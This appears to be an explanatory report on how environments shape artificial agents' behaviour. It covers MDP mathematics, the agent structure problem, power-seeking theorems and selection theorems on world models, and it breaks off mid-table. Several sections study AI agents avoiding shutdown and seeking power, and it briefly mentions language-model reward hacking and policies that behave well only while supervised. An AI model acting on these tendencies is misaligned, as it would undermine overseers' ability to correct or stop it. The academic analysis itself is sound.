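# How Environments Shape What Artificial Agents Do and Whether They Look Like Agents

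## Environments, agents and the appearance of purpose

An artificial agent is a program or machine that takes in observations and produces actions, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, a chess program, or a language model that can run commands on a computer. Its environment is everything it acts on and receives observations and rewards from. How well the same program performs and how purposeful it looks can both change with its environment, so explaining or predicting its behaviour requires working out how much of that behaviour comes from the environment. The evidence comes from mathematical proofs, experiments in small simulated worlds and on language models, incidents with deployed systems, and studies of how people decide that something is an agent.

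Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, gave the best-known illustration in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his 1969 book *The Sciences of the Artificial*. An ant walks home across a beach, climbing a steep little dune at an angle, going round a pebble and stopping to meet another ant. Simon sketches the path and shows it, unlabelled, to a friend, who might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope or of a boat beating upwind. The path is hard to describe geometrically, and Simon attributes this to the beach. The ant knows roughly where home is, cannot see far, and deals with each obstacle as it comes. Simon suspected that an ant-sized machine with a few rules, such as taking steep slopes at an angle and going round whatever it cannot cross, would behave much as the ant does.

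The claim is narrower than it first looks, because the beach accounts for the windings of the path but its overall direction comes from the ant. When Simon extended the hypothesis to human thinking, he made a large concession by counting the contents of a person's memory as part of the environment. How simple a creature looks therefore depends partly on what is counted as part of the creature and what is counted as its environment.

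The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's *Vehicles* (1984) is a book of thought experiments about simple machines that appear to have purposes. One of the first has two light sensors at the front and two driven wheels at the back. A wire runs from each sensor to the wheel on the same side, and more light makes the wheel turn faster. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor receives more light and the left wheel speeds up, so the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp, and slows down as the light fades. Braitenberg called this vehicle a coward. If the wires are crossed, the vehicle swings towards the lamp and accelerates into it, which looks like aggression. Braitenberg used the word "love" for a version with uncrossed wires in which light slows the wheels, so that the vehicle turns towards the lamp and comes to rest facing it.

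*Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, Shalizi's review of the book, describes Braitenberg's procedure as adding parts until "mental, intentional descriptions become irresistible". Braitenberg concluded that designing a mechanism that does something is easier than working out from the outside how an existing one does it, which he called the law of uphill analysis and downhill synthesis. The appearance of purpose also depends partly on the environment. In an evenly lit room, each vehicle's two sensors give the same reading and its wheels turn at the same speed, so the coward and the aggressor drive in identical straight lines, and an observer could not tell them apart without bringing in a lamp.

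### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, defines agents and environments exactly. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then changes state and returns a new observation and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule, learned or written, that maps what it has observed to its actions. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat everything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors, and also the calculation of its reward, even if that calculation runs inside the robot.

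The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP, a list of six things:

$$(S, A, P, R, \mu, \gamma)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$; this rule is the environment's dynamics. $R(s,a)$ is the reward, $\mu$ the distribution of starting states, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next, so that the earlier history adds nothing. The value of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the discounted reward it collects on average:

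$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ \pi\right]$$

A reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of an immediate one when $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 90 per cent when $\gamma = 0.99$. An optimal policy has the highest value from every state. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) recall the classical result that every MDP has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and does not change over time.

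Sutton and Barto's example of a can-collecting robot shows how the dynamics alone can change which behaviour is best. The robot's battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1. If the battery runs out during a search, the robot gets a reward of −3, and someone rescues it and recharges it fully. Suppose that a search yields two cans on average and waiting yields half a can, that a search has an even chance of running a high battery down to low, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. Then recharging is the best action on a low battery if the chance of the battery lasting through another search is below about 80 per cent, and searching is best above that. A robot that goes back to recharge looks prudent and one that keeps searching looks reckless, although both may be acting optimally for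 the same rewards, with different batteries.

In many environments the agent does not see the full state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a set of possible observations $\Omega$ and a rule $O(o \mid s', a)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The best the agent can do is to keep a probability for each state it might be in, its belief $b$, and to revise it after every step:

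$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

In an MDP, a policy can choose each action from the current state alone. But in a building with two junctions that look identical, where the correct turn at one is wrong at the other, a robot has to remember how it got there. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, represents this memory as an internal state $z_t$. The agent updates $z_t$ from its last action and the new observation, then uses it to pick the next action.

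### Features of environment structure

Researchers have varied nine features of environments in the proofs and experiments on this subject. Most of these features correspond to a particular part of the definitions above.

| Feature | What varies | Place in the formal model |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Whether the agent can undo the effects of an action | $P$ |
| Resets | Whether, and when, the world goes back to a starting state | $\mu$ and the rule that ends an episode |
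| Horizon | How far ahead rewards still count | The number of steps, or $\gamma$ |
| Chance | How much outcomes differ after the same action in the same state | $P$ |
| Observability | How much of the state reaches the agent | $\Omega$ and $O$ |
| Scarcity | How much energy, food, time or money the world supplies | $S$, $P$ and $R$ |
| Other agents | Who else acts, and how they respond | $P$, which now depends on their policies |
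| Reward channel | What the reward measures, what computes it, and whether the agent can interfere | $R$ |
| Spread of levels | Which layouts or tasks the agent meets in training, and how often | A distribution over whole MDPs |

Some settings of these features remove a problem. When the horizon is one step, a common case called the contextual bandit, the agent has no later situation to prepare for. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) points out that actions in this case have no influence on the next state. The features also overlap. A level is one particular layout or task from the training distribution, and an agent that cannot tell which level it is in faces a form of partial observability, because the level's identity is the hidden part of the state. Other learning agents cause a different difficulty, because the dynamics change as their policies change, and the agent's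 past experience goes out of date.

### One rule in two rooms

Changing any one of these features raises three separate questions. The first is which behaviour is now optimal. This is a mathematical question that can be answered without building an agent, and the theorems on power-seeking are answers of this kind. The second is what training in the environment produces. This has to be tested empirically, because learners often stop short of the optimum and quite different policies can earn the same reward. The third is what an observer infers, which is a separate question because the observer sees only some runs in some settings.

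A small robot on a square grid can sense only whether the neighbouring cells are open, and it follows one fixed rule. If the cell on its left is open, it turns left and steps in. Otherwise it steps straight ahead if it can, and if it can't, it turns right and tries again. In the middle of a large empty room, the cell on its left is always open, so the robot turns left at every step. It circles the same four cells forever, and an observer would call it aimless or broken.

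A robot that stays against the left wall will always solve a maze of narrow corridors with one exit and no loops, an example given in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024). It travels each corridor at most once in each direction before reaching the exit, so a maze of $n$ cells takes at most $2(n-1)$ steps, or 198 for a hundred cells. The robot backs out of dead ends, and it still gets out if the exit or its starting point changes. People take this kind of persistence as a sign of a goal, even though the rule the robot follows doesn't refer to an exit.

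Whether the rule is optimal depends on the reward. If all that counts is getting out eventually, no policy can beat it. Sutton and Barto mention a common alternative for mazes, a reward of −1 for every step before escape. Suppose the exit is one step to the robot's right and the other 98 cells of the maze lie beyond an opening on its left. The robot then explores all 98 and leaves on step 197, where a robot with a map would have left on step one. (A robot without a map could not have known which way to turn, so observability matters here too.)

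Suppose a learner is trained only in mazes without loops and is rewarded for getting out. A wall-following rule and a planner with a map would score the same, so the reward would not select for either one. If some mazes with a free-standing block of wall are then added, a wall-follower that starts beside the block, with the block on its left, circles it forever, and the planner scores higher. Someone who had watched the learner only in mazes without loops could not have told whether it was following walls or planning.

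### The agent structure problem

Behaving like an agent is therefore different from being built like one, and how far the first implies the second is an open question. *Agent-Structure Problem*, a topic page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion has taken place, defines the problem as whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure that makes them agentic. Definitions of "agent" also vary. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) reserves the word for systems with a certain internal architecture, whereas in reinforcement learning anything that picks the actions is an agent, including a wall-follower. Abel and colleagues think the word is used loosely because the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent.

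In Altair's working account, an agent's structure has three parts: a model of the world that updates on observations, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of candidate actions, and a representation of values used to choose among those results. The wall-follower has none of them. *Behavior versus structure*, a short explanatory page, compares this to sorting programs, which return the same ordered list through different steps. For agents, the difference matters in practice because internal structure determines what a system will do in untested situations.

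To make the question precise, Altair proposes running every possible policy in every environment of some class, discarding those that perform poorly, and asking how much agent structure the remaining policies must have. A look-up table, which pairs every possible history of observations with an action, can copy any agent perfectly for a finite stretch of behaviour without having agent structure. But the table would be enormous. A robot with four wall sensors can receive 16 different observations at each step, which makes about a trillion possible histories after ten steps. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood uses this size as the basis for a test. Correct answers alone can never rule out a table, but the smallest possible table grows with the number of cases tested, so a program that answers correctly and is shorter than that minimum must work some other way.

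A limit on length does not rule out the wall-follower, which fits in three lines. Only a wider class of environments can rule it out, which is why Altair wants the class to be diverse.

*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) sets a stricter standard. The statement to prove is roughly that a system which robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of outcomes very probably contains a world model and a search process, each a distinct part that exchanges only limited information with the rest. Showing that a system behaves as if it had these parts does not meet this standard. Neither does a proof that assumes an MDP, since the real world has hidden state. One commenter objected that for any agent with separate modelling and planning, one can write another that reaches the same plans with the two intermixed, though it uses more computation. If that is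 right, good performance alone cannot guarantee that modelling and planning are separate, and a theorem would need another premise, perhaps about efficiency.

Language models have made the dispute less hypothetical. *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, argues that the models of the time were capable without apparent agent structure, and describes them as vast collections of short computations that can feed into one another. Part of its evidence is reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a task's checks while violating its intent. The models' attempts at this looked like one more thing to try, not part of a larger plan. Commenters answered that simple steps can add up to real reasoning, and that a model can draw on its internal states from earlier in a text as well as on the words it has written. The post concedes that long written chains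 of reasoning may make its argument moot, which is a big concession because such chains give a model room to plan.

There are also partial results in the other direction, called *selection theorems*, which start from good performance and derive something about the internal structure of whatever achieved it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves several for agents with low average regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable return and the return the agent gets. On certain structured families of prediction tasks, an agent with low regret must carry predictive information about its environment, and which information depends on the tasks. If only escape counts, an agent needs nothing like a map to escape from mazes without loops, because a wall-follower has zero regret.

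## Proofs about which behaviour an environment makes optimal

Agents with very different goals may still find the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence, which Stephen Omohundro put forward in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of this thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their theorems, the tendency follows from the structure of the environment. If an agent can reach either a dead end or several other places, the best policy for most reward functions avoids the dead end.

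### A world without a fixed reward

Turner and colleagues leave the reward out of a Markov decision process so that they can study what an environment makes possible before specifying a goal. Their running example has eight states. From the start, the agent can enter the left room, the right room, or a dead end where it stays forever, as if it had been switched off. The left room has an entrance and two further states, $a$ and $b$. The agent can stay in $a$, but from $b$ it must return to $a$ immediately. The right room has an entrance and the states $c$ and $d$, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. Neither room has a way back to the start.

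An option in this world is a *visit distribution*, a list of how often a policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a vector with a 1 for the state the agent is in at time $t$ and a 0 for every other state. When $\gamma = 0.5$, the discounted visits always add up to 2. An agent in the dead end can only stay there, which gives 2 visits to the dead end. An agent in $a$ has two options. It can stay, which gives 2 visits to $a$, or alternate between $a$ and $b$, which gives 4/3 visits to $a$ and 2/3 to $b$. An agent in $c$ can stay, alternate between $c$ and $d$, or move to $d$ and remain there. The value of a policy is the sum over states of the discounted visits to each state times its reward.

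Power, on this account, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, Turner and colleagues draw reward functions $R$ from a distribution $D$ and average the value $V^*_R$ of the best policy for each:

$$\text{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and it equals 1 when $\gamma = 0.5$.

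Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. One such number averages 1/2, and the larger of two averages 2/3. In the dead end, the agent averages 1/2 per step. From $c$ it can settle in the better of $c$ and $d$ and average 2/3 per step. From $a$ it can spend every odd-numbered step in the better of $a$ and $b$, but it must spend every even-numbered step in $a$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the odd-numbered steps carry two thirds of the weight, so the average is $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.61$.

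| State | Average optimal value, uniform rewards | POWER, uniform rewards | POWER, rewards chosen to reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3 |
| $a$ (left room) | 1.11 | 0.61 | 2 |
| $c$ (right room) | 1.17 | 0.67 | 1 |

The last column uses a reward function from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosopher's critique of these theorems. The reward is 3 in the dead end, 2 in $a$ and $b$, 1 in $c$ and $d$, and 0 elsewhere. If the distribution puts all its probability on this function, the dead end has the most POWER and the right room the least. POWER therefore depends on which goals go into the average, and showing that the right room is more powerful in general requires a way of comparing goals that doesn't depend on one chosen distribution.

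### What "most reward functions" means

The comparison relies on a symmetry. Swapping the two entrances, and also swapping $a$ with $c$ and $b$ with $d$, maps everything the agent can do in the left room to something it can do in the right room, where it can also stay in $d$. In the paper's terms, the right room contains a copy of the left one.

If a reward function makes going left better than going right, applying the same swap to its rewards makes going right better, because the right room then offers the same visits at the same rewards that the left room offered before. Each left-favouring function has its own right-favouring partner, so among all the rearrangements of a set of rewards, at least as many favour right as favour left. To define "most", Turner and colleagues take a reward function, form every rearrangement of its rewards over the states (its *orbit*), and count how many favour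 each action, ignoring ties, which they compare to a vote. They use this definition throughout the paper.

Thorstad's rewards can be assigned to the eight states in 1,680 different ways. For an agent that doesn't discount, entering the dead end is the only best choice in 321 of these (19 per cent), including the original assignment. It ties for best with another choice in 149, and in the remaining 1,210 it is worse than going into one of the rooms.

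### The theorems and their conditions

The result on keeping options open holds for every discount factor. If the options behind one action contain a copy of the options behind another, the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions, in the sense of the vote. This requires that the agent can enter the region behind each action only by choosing that action at the fork. A companion result, that the action with more options tends to lead to more POWER, requires that the agent can't return to the fork after choosing the narrower region. Some of the behaviour these results cover is harmless. For instance, they suggest that optimal policies in a room with a vase tend not to smash the vase straight away, since that would reduce the available options.

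Exact copies are rare, so Turner and colleagues prove another result for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited run. For such an agent, only the pattern it finally settles into matters, such as staying in $c$ or alternating between $a$ and $b$. If one set of these patterns contains a copy of another, and the two sets share no states with the remaining patterns, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. So if there are at least three states where an agent can stay forever, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. Designers usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, which makes it one of many states where the agent could stay. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive lets the agent reach thousands of other states where it could stay.

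The result about shutdown depends on the agent not discounting future reward. Suppose every state in the example gives a reward of 1 except one, which gives 0. A discounting agent does better in the dead end than in the left room if the zero-reward state is the left entrance or $a$, and does worse only if it is the dead end itself. So, of the three reward functions that favour one of these actions over the other, two favour shutting down. Thorstad's summary of the theorem extends it to every discount rate, which this example shows is incorrect. By continuity, the results on POWER do carry over to discount factors close enough to 1.

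The theorem on resting places also doesn't determine the route an agent takes. A robot that avoids idling forever in the middle of a room may still pass through the middle. Nor is the action that leads to more POWER always more likely to be optimal. In a counterexample from the paper's appendix, one action leads to a state with POWER 0.75 and another to a state with POWER 0.67, but when rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, the first action is optimal only a third of the time. The state with more POWER gives access to everything the other does, but for most reward functions going there is a detour.

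These results all assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite environment it observes fully. The paper offers only a conjecture about the behaviour that worries people most, accumulating resources at the expense of others.

### Decision-makers that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents act optimally. It reduces Pac-Man to three outcomes: dying, eating a cherry and eating an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and dying has the highest utility in two of them.

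Their general condition is *retargetability*. A decision procedure takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. It is $n$-fold retargetable from dying to surviving if every setting that leads to death has $n$ rearrangements that lead to survival, and no two settings share a rearrangement, so at least $n$ times as many settings lead to survival as to death. In the Pac-Man example, $n$ is 2.

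A procedure that picks one of the three outcomes at random also satisfies the condition, although it has no goal. It survives two times in three because two of the three outcomes involve surviving. A procedure that always picks death doesn't satisfy the condition. The theorem is therefore about how many outcomes involve surviving, how many involve dying, and how freely the procedure can reach them, all of which have little to do with ambition.

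How much changing the rewards can change an agent's behaviour also depends on how well its learning algorithm explores. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer collects keys and swords in a temple. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, whatever rewards the items carry. If an algorithm can reach the next few rooms, swapping the rewards for the key in the first room and the sword further on is enough to make it go for the sword. They speculate that better learning algorithms will in general be more retargetable, and so show stronger tendencies of this kind.

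### Goals compatible with training

Training shapes an agent's goal, so the goal is not a random draw from all possible reward functions. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) model this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by defining the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Rewards in states the agent never visited in training have no effect on its training behaviour, so rearranging them in any reward function in the set gives another function in the set.

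They then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a final state, where the agent receives a reward once. Carrying on leads to other unvisited states, some of which it can revisit repeatedly. Suppose a goal in the set favours shutdown. Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and a state the agent can keep revisiting produces a goal that favours carrying on, provided that the discounted number of visits to the second state exceeds 1. If $n$ states meet this condition, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90 per cent.

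The discount factor determines how many states qualify. A state in which the agent can remain qualifies if the agent can reach it within 22 steps when $\gamma = 0.9$, or within 459 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal drawn uniformly at random from the compatible set. They also assume finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards, a high discount factor, and no way for the agent to get from the new state back to any state it saw in training. The random draw is the most important assumption. Real learners tend to treat new situations like the familiar ones they resemble, so the rewards they implicitly assign to unvisited states are unlikely to be random. Their proof establishes that training behaviour alone does not determine how an agent responds to shutdown. How agents trained by a particular method respond is an empirical question.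 One way the training can go wrong is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

### From optimal to trained behaviour

In the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicted from the theorems that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) were more careful about trained systems, noting that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will try to maximise reward outside the training distribution. The original paper also warns that learned policies are rarely optimal and that the results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

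Thorstad calls the claim that power would help agents achieve many different goals *goal realisation*, and the claim that many agents would pursue power *goal pursuit*. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The argument for existential catastrophe depends on an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

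The bank example has less force against the theorems than against informal arguments. An optimal policy in a Markov decision process already takes into account everything the reward function covers, including any scruples about robbery. An agent that maximises such a function will therefore pursue power whenever it is worth having on balance. The dispute then shifts to which reward functions are likely, and here Thorstad has a better objection, which is that an agent maximises its own values, not rearrangements of them. It isn't just luck that someone who would help an old lady across the street doesn't want to rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make a criminal character more likely.

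The training-compatible goal set is a partial reply, since it excludes the rearrangements that training would have ruled out. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) goes further and argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. A policy with such goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and the resulting reward would strengthen those goals. This argument assumes that the policy already has broad misaligned goals and understands its supervision, so it can't show that ordinary training produces such a policy.

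### Randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument an assumption that many critics reject, that the desires of a superintelligent agent, Sia, are drawn at random from all possible desires. Sia assigns each way the world could turn out an independent random value, from a distribution that favours none of them, and maximises expected utility. For any two courses of action, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either.

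This result is compatible with a strong tendency towards instrumental convergence. Suppose a thousand complete plans begin with buying a computer and ten don't, and each leads to a different certain outcome whose value is drawn from the same distribution. Any plan is as likely to be better than any other as it is to be worse, but the best plan begins with buying a computer 99 per cent of the time. Gallow finds a similar effect in a game where Sia is offered one prize a day and the game ends when Sia takes one. With ten prizes, Sia declines the first 90 per cent of the time.

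So Gallow accepts that there are biases towards choices that allow more choices later, towards preserving one's desires and towards leaving less to chance, but denies that any of them amounts to a bias towards survival or power. For example, in another game Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if Sia survives. Because playing leads to more choices, Sia with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. What the biases lead Sia to do depends on the decision it faces, and Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all possible decisions. In this report's terms, a distribution over goals predicts little without a description of the environment.

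Other critics dispute the argument's concepts. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even goal preservation, the most secure item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require it.

The best reply on behalf of convergence comes from Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, who works with finite decision trees and arbitrary utilities over final outcomes instead of discounted rewards. Each position in a tree gives the agent a set of lotteries, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes it could bring about. The agent's utility function is random, drawn from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules nothing out and excludes complete indifference.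 Tarsney proves results for three ways in which one position can offer more power than another:

- If its lotteries include all of the other position's and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it.
- If its lotteries extend beyond the other position's in every direction, a random agent is certain to choose it, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.
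- If its lotteries include those of the other position only after a relabelling of outcomes, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it as the other, but possibly no more likely.

Survival usually gives an agent more power than death, on the idealising assumption that a living agent could produce the same outcomes as a dead one by doing nothing. This assumption is a central point of disagreement between the two philosophers. Gallow lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about, so being alive and idle counts as a different outcome from being dead. The living agent's possible outcomes then no longer include all of the dead agent's.

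Tarsney also proves that no notion of power of this kind can rank every pair of options, since most real choices open some possibilities and close others. In Gallow's roulette game, for example, only the safe option guarantees survival, but playing keeps later choices open, so neither offers every possibility the other does. The ranking is more useful when absolute power is more attainable, because an agent that could bring about any lottery could also bring about every lottery that any alternative offers. Convergence therefore predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-total control and rather little about an agent with a modest range of actions.

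*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes an argument that needs no distribution over goals. An agent is less likely to achieve a goal that takes time if people might revoke the goal along the way. An agent that is certain of its goal, and sees no benefit in correction, therefore gains if people become less likely to intervene, whatever the goal is. Clark concedes that this gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, which is not enough for a prediction. An agent that is unsure of its objective may do better by deferring to people.

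### Environment changes that would remove the tendency

Reversibility has the clearest effect. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most the range of possible rewards times $1-\gamma$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the difference is at most 0.01. If the dead end and both rooms in the example had doors back to the start, an agent that doesn't discount could get from anywhere to the resting place with the most reward, and time spent in the dead end wouldn't lower its average reward in the long run. A switched-off machine that someone will reliably switch on again, with its goal unchanged, is in a similar position.

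A horizon of one step ($\gamma = 0$) also removes the tendency, because rewards beyond the next state no longer count. If the rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, the dead end, the left entrance and the right entrance are each the best next state a third of the time.

Thorstad reverses the count by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough to contain copies of both rooms, the theorem favours entering it. Thorstad argues that either designers can neutralise the threat by adding harmless states behind the off switch, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as a single outcome, in which case counting states was never a good guide to behaviour. The second alternative seems right for most goals anyone would train. If a goal depends only on how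 many keys and swords the agent holds, for example, all parts of Dreamland are equivalent. But the states outside Dreamland also count as different only if they differ in ways that matter to the goal, so the fewer such differences there are, the weaker the tendency to avoid shutdown.

Designers can also choose the reward. An agent that receives −1 for every step it keeps running, and 0 once it has shut down, should shut down immediately if continuing brings no other reward. The designer has picked a reward function from the minority, which leaves the count over rearrangements unchanged. This choice does break an assumption of Krakovna and Kramar, whose argument requires that no reward be negative, since otherwise revisiting a state could make things worse. Irregular randomness in the dynamics has a weaker effect. It can destroy the exact copies that the theorems need, but an environment with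 almost the same structure may well produce almost the same tendency. Turner and colleagues leave that case to future work.

For trained agents, the range of training situations also matters. Krakovna and Kramar's result assumes that the agent first meets the shutdown choice, and the states that follow it, after training. If training includes that choice and rewards the agent for accepting shutdown, every goal compatible with training must make accepting it optimal there, and the rewards of the states involved can no longer be rearranged freely. They could be again if the agent faced an unfamiliar kind of shutdown that led to states it had never visited.

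## Proofs about what an agent must know of its environment

The theorems on power-seeking derive what an optimal agent would do in a given environment. Selection theorems instead start from an agent's success and derive what the agent must be like, and several concern what it must know about its environment. Researchers say that an agent has a world model if it contains information from which someone could predict or recover the environment's dynamics. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that agents could do without one, because the world is its own best model. For example, a wall-following agent can check the wall again at every step, so it doesn't need to store a copy. The proofs help show when checking the environment directly is no longer enough.

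### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." More than 1,700 works cite it, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*. The title suggests that anything that can control a system, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature, must contain a model of that system.

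The proof establishes much less. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcome vary as little as possible, measured by entropy. They show that a good regulator with no unnecessary complexity has one fixed response to each state of the system, and they count this mapping from states to responses as the model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the mapping could give the same response to every state. Suppose a house stays at exactly 5°C with the heating off and drifts between 18°C and 22°C with it on. A regulator that never turns the heating on makes the temperature vary least, so it counts as both a good regulator and a model of the house.

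Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement that covers every good regulator. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates from sensory input. A belief here is just a set of states the environment might be in. These beliefs belong to the observer's interpretation and may be trivial. Braitenberg's simplest vehicles have no memory, so an observer can attribute to each only one belief, which never changes.

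### Adapting to changes in the environment

Proving more about what an agent must know takes a harder test than regulating one system. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) requires the agent to do well after many different changes to its environment.

Suppose a captain decides each morning whether to sail, and scores 1 for sailing on a calm day or staying in port on a stormy one. Storms come on 30 per cent of days and follow most low barometer readings, so the best policy is to stay in port when the reading is low. One day the captain learns that the needle has jammed at low. If readings only reflect the weather, the jammed needle carries no information, the chance of a storm is 30 per cent, and the captain should sail. If low readings caused storms, the captain should stay in port. Past records of readings and storms fit both accounts equally well, so a captain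 who reliably responds correctly to such news must know something about causes that the records don't contain.

Changes of this kind can also reveal probabilities. Suppose the captain has no barometer, and an onlooker who doesn't know the climate proposes a series of altered worlds. In each, a storm is forced with probability $q$, and otherwise the weather is as usual. The chance of a storm is then $q + 0.3(1-q)$, which passes one half at $q = 2/7$. If the onlooker sees the captain switch from sailing to staying at $q = 2/7$, they can calculate that the usual chance of a storm is 0.3.

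Richens and Everitt consider "local" changes, which reset a variable using only its own previous value, and random mixtures of them. For almost all decision problems that meet their conditions, the optimal policies under all these mixtures determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the agent's score. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to its regret, and weak causal links may go undetected. Conversely, they prove that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies under such changes.

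"Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how much the score varies but not its average. A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment, as the captain's decision doesn't affect the weather. The theorem therefore covers classification and forecasting but not a robot whose actions determine what it faces next. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequential decisions in 2025, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026).

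### Recovering probabilities from compound goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals instead. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and no reward. The agent observes the state fully and can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

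Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens with probability $P$ at each push, and an onlooker wants to find $P$ by watching the robot. The onlooker gives it an either-or goal:

- raise the left arm, then push the door ten times and have it open at most $k$ times; or
- raise the right arm, then push the door ten times and have it open more than $k$ times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens. Once it has raised an arm, it can only keep returning to the closed door and pushing, so its first action shows which alternative it is betting on. If $P = 0.7$, the chances are as follows.

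| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right arm |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right arm |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left arm |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left arm |

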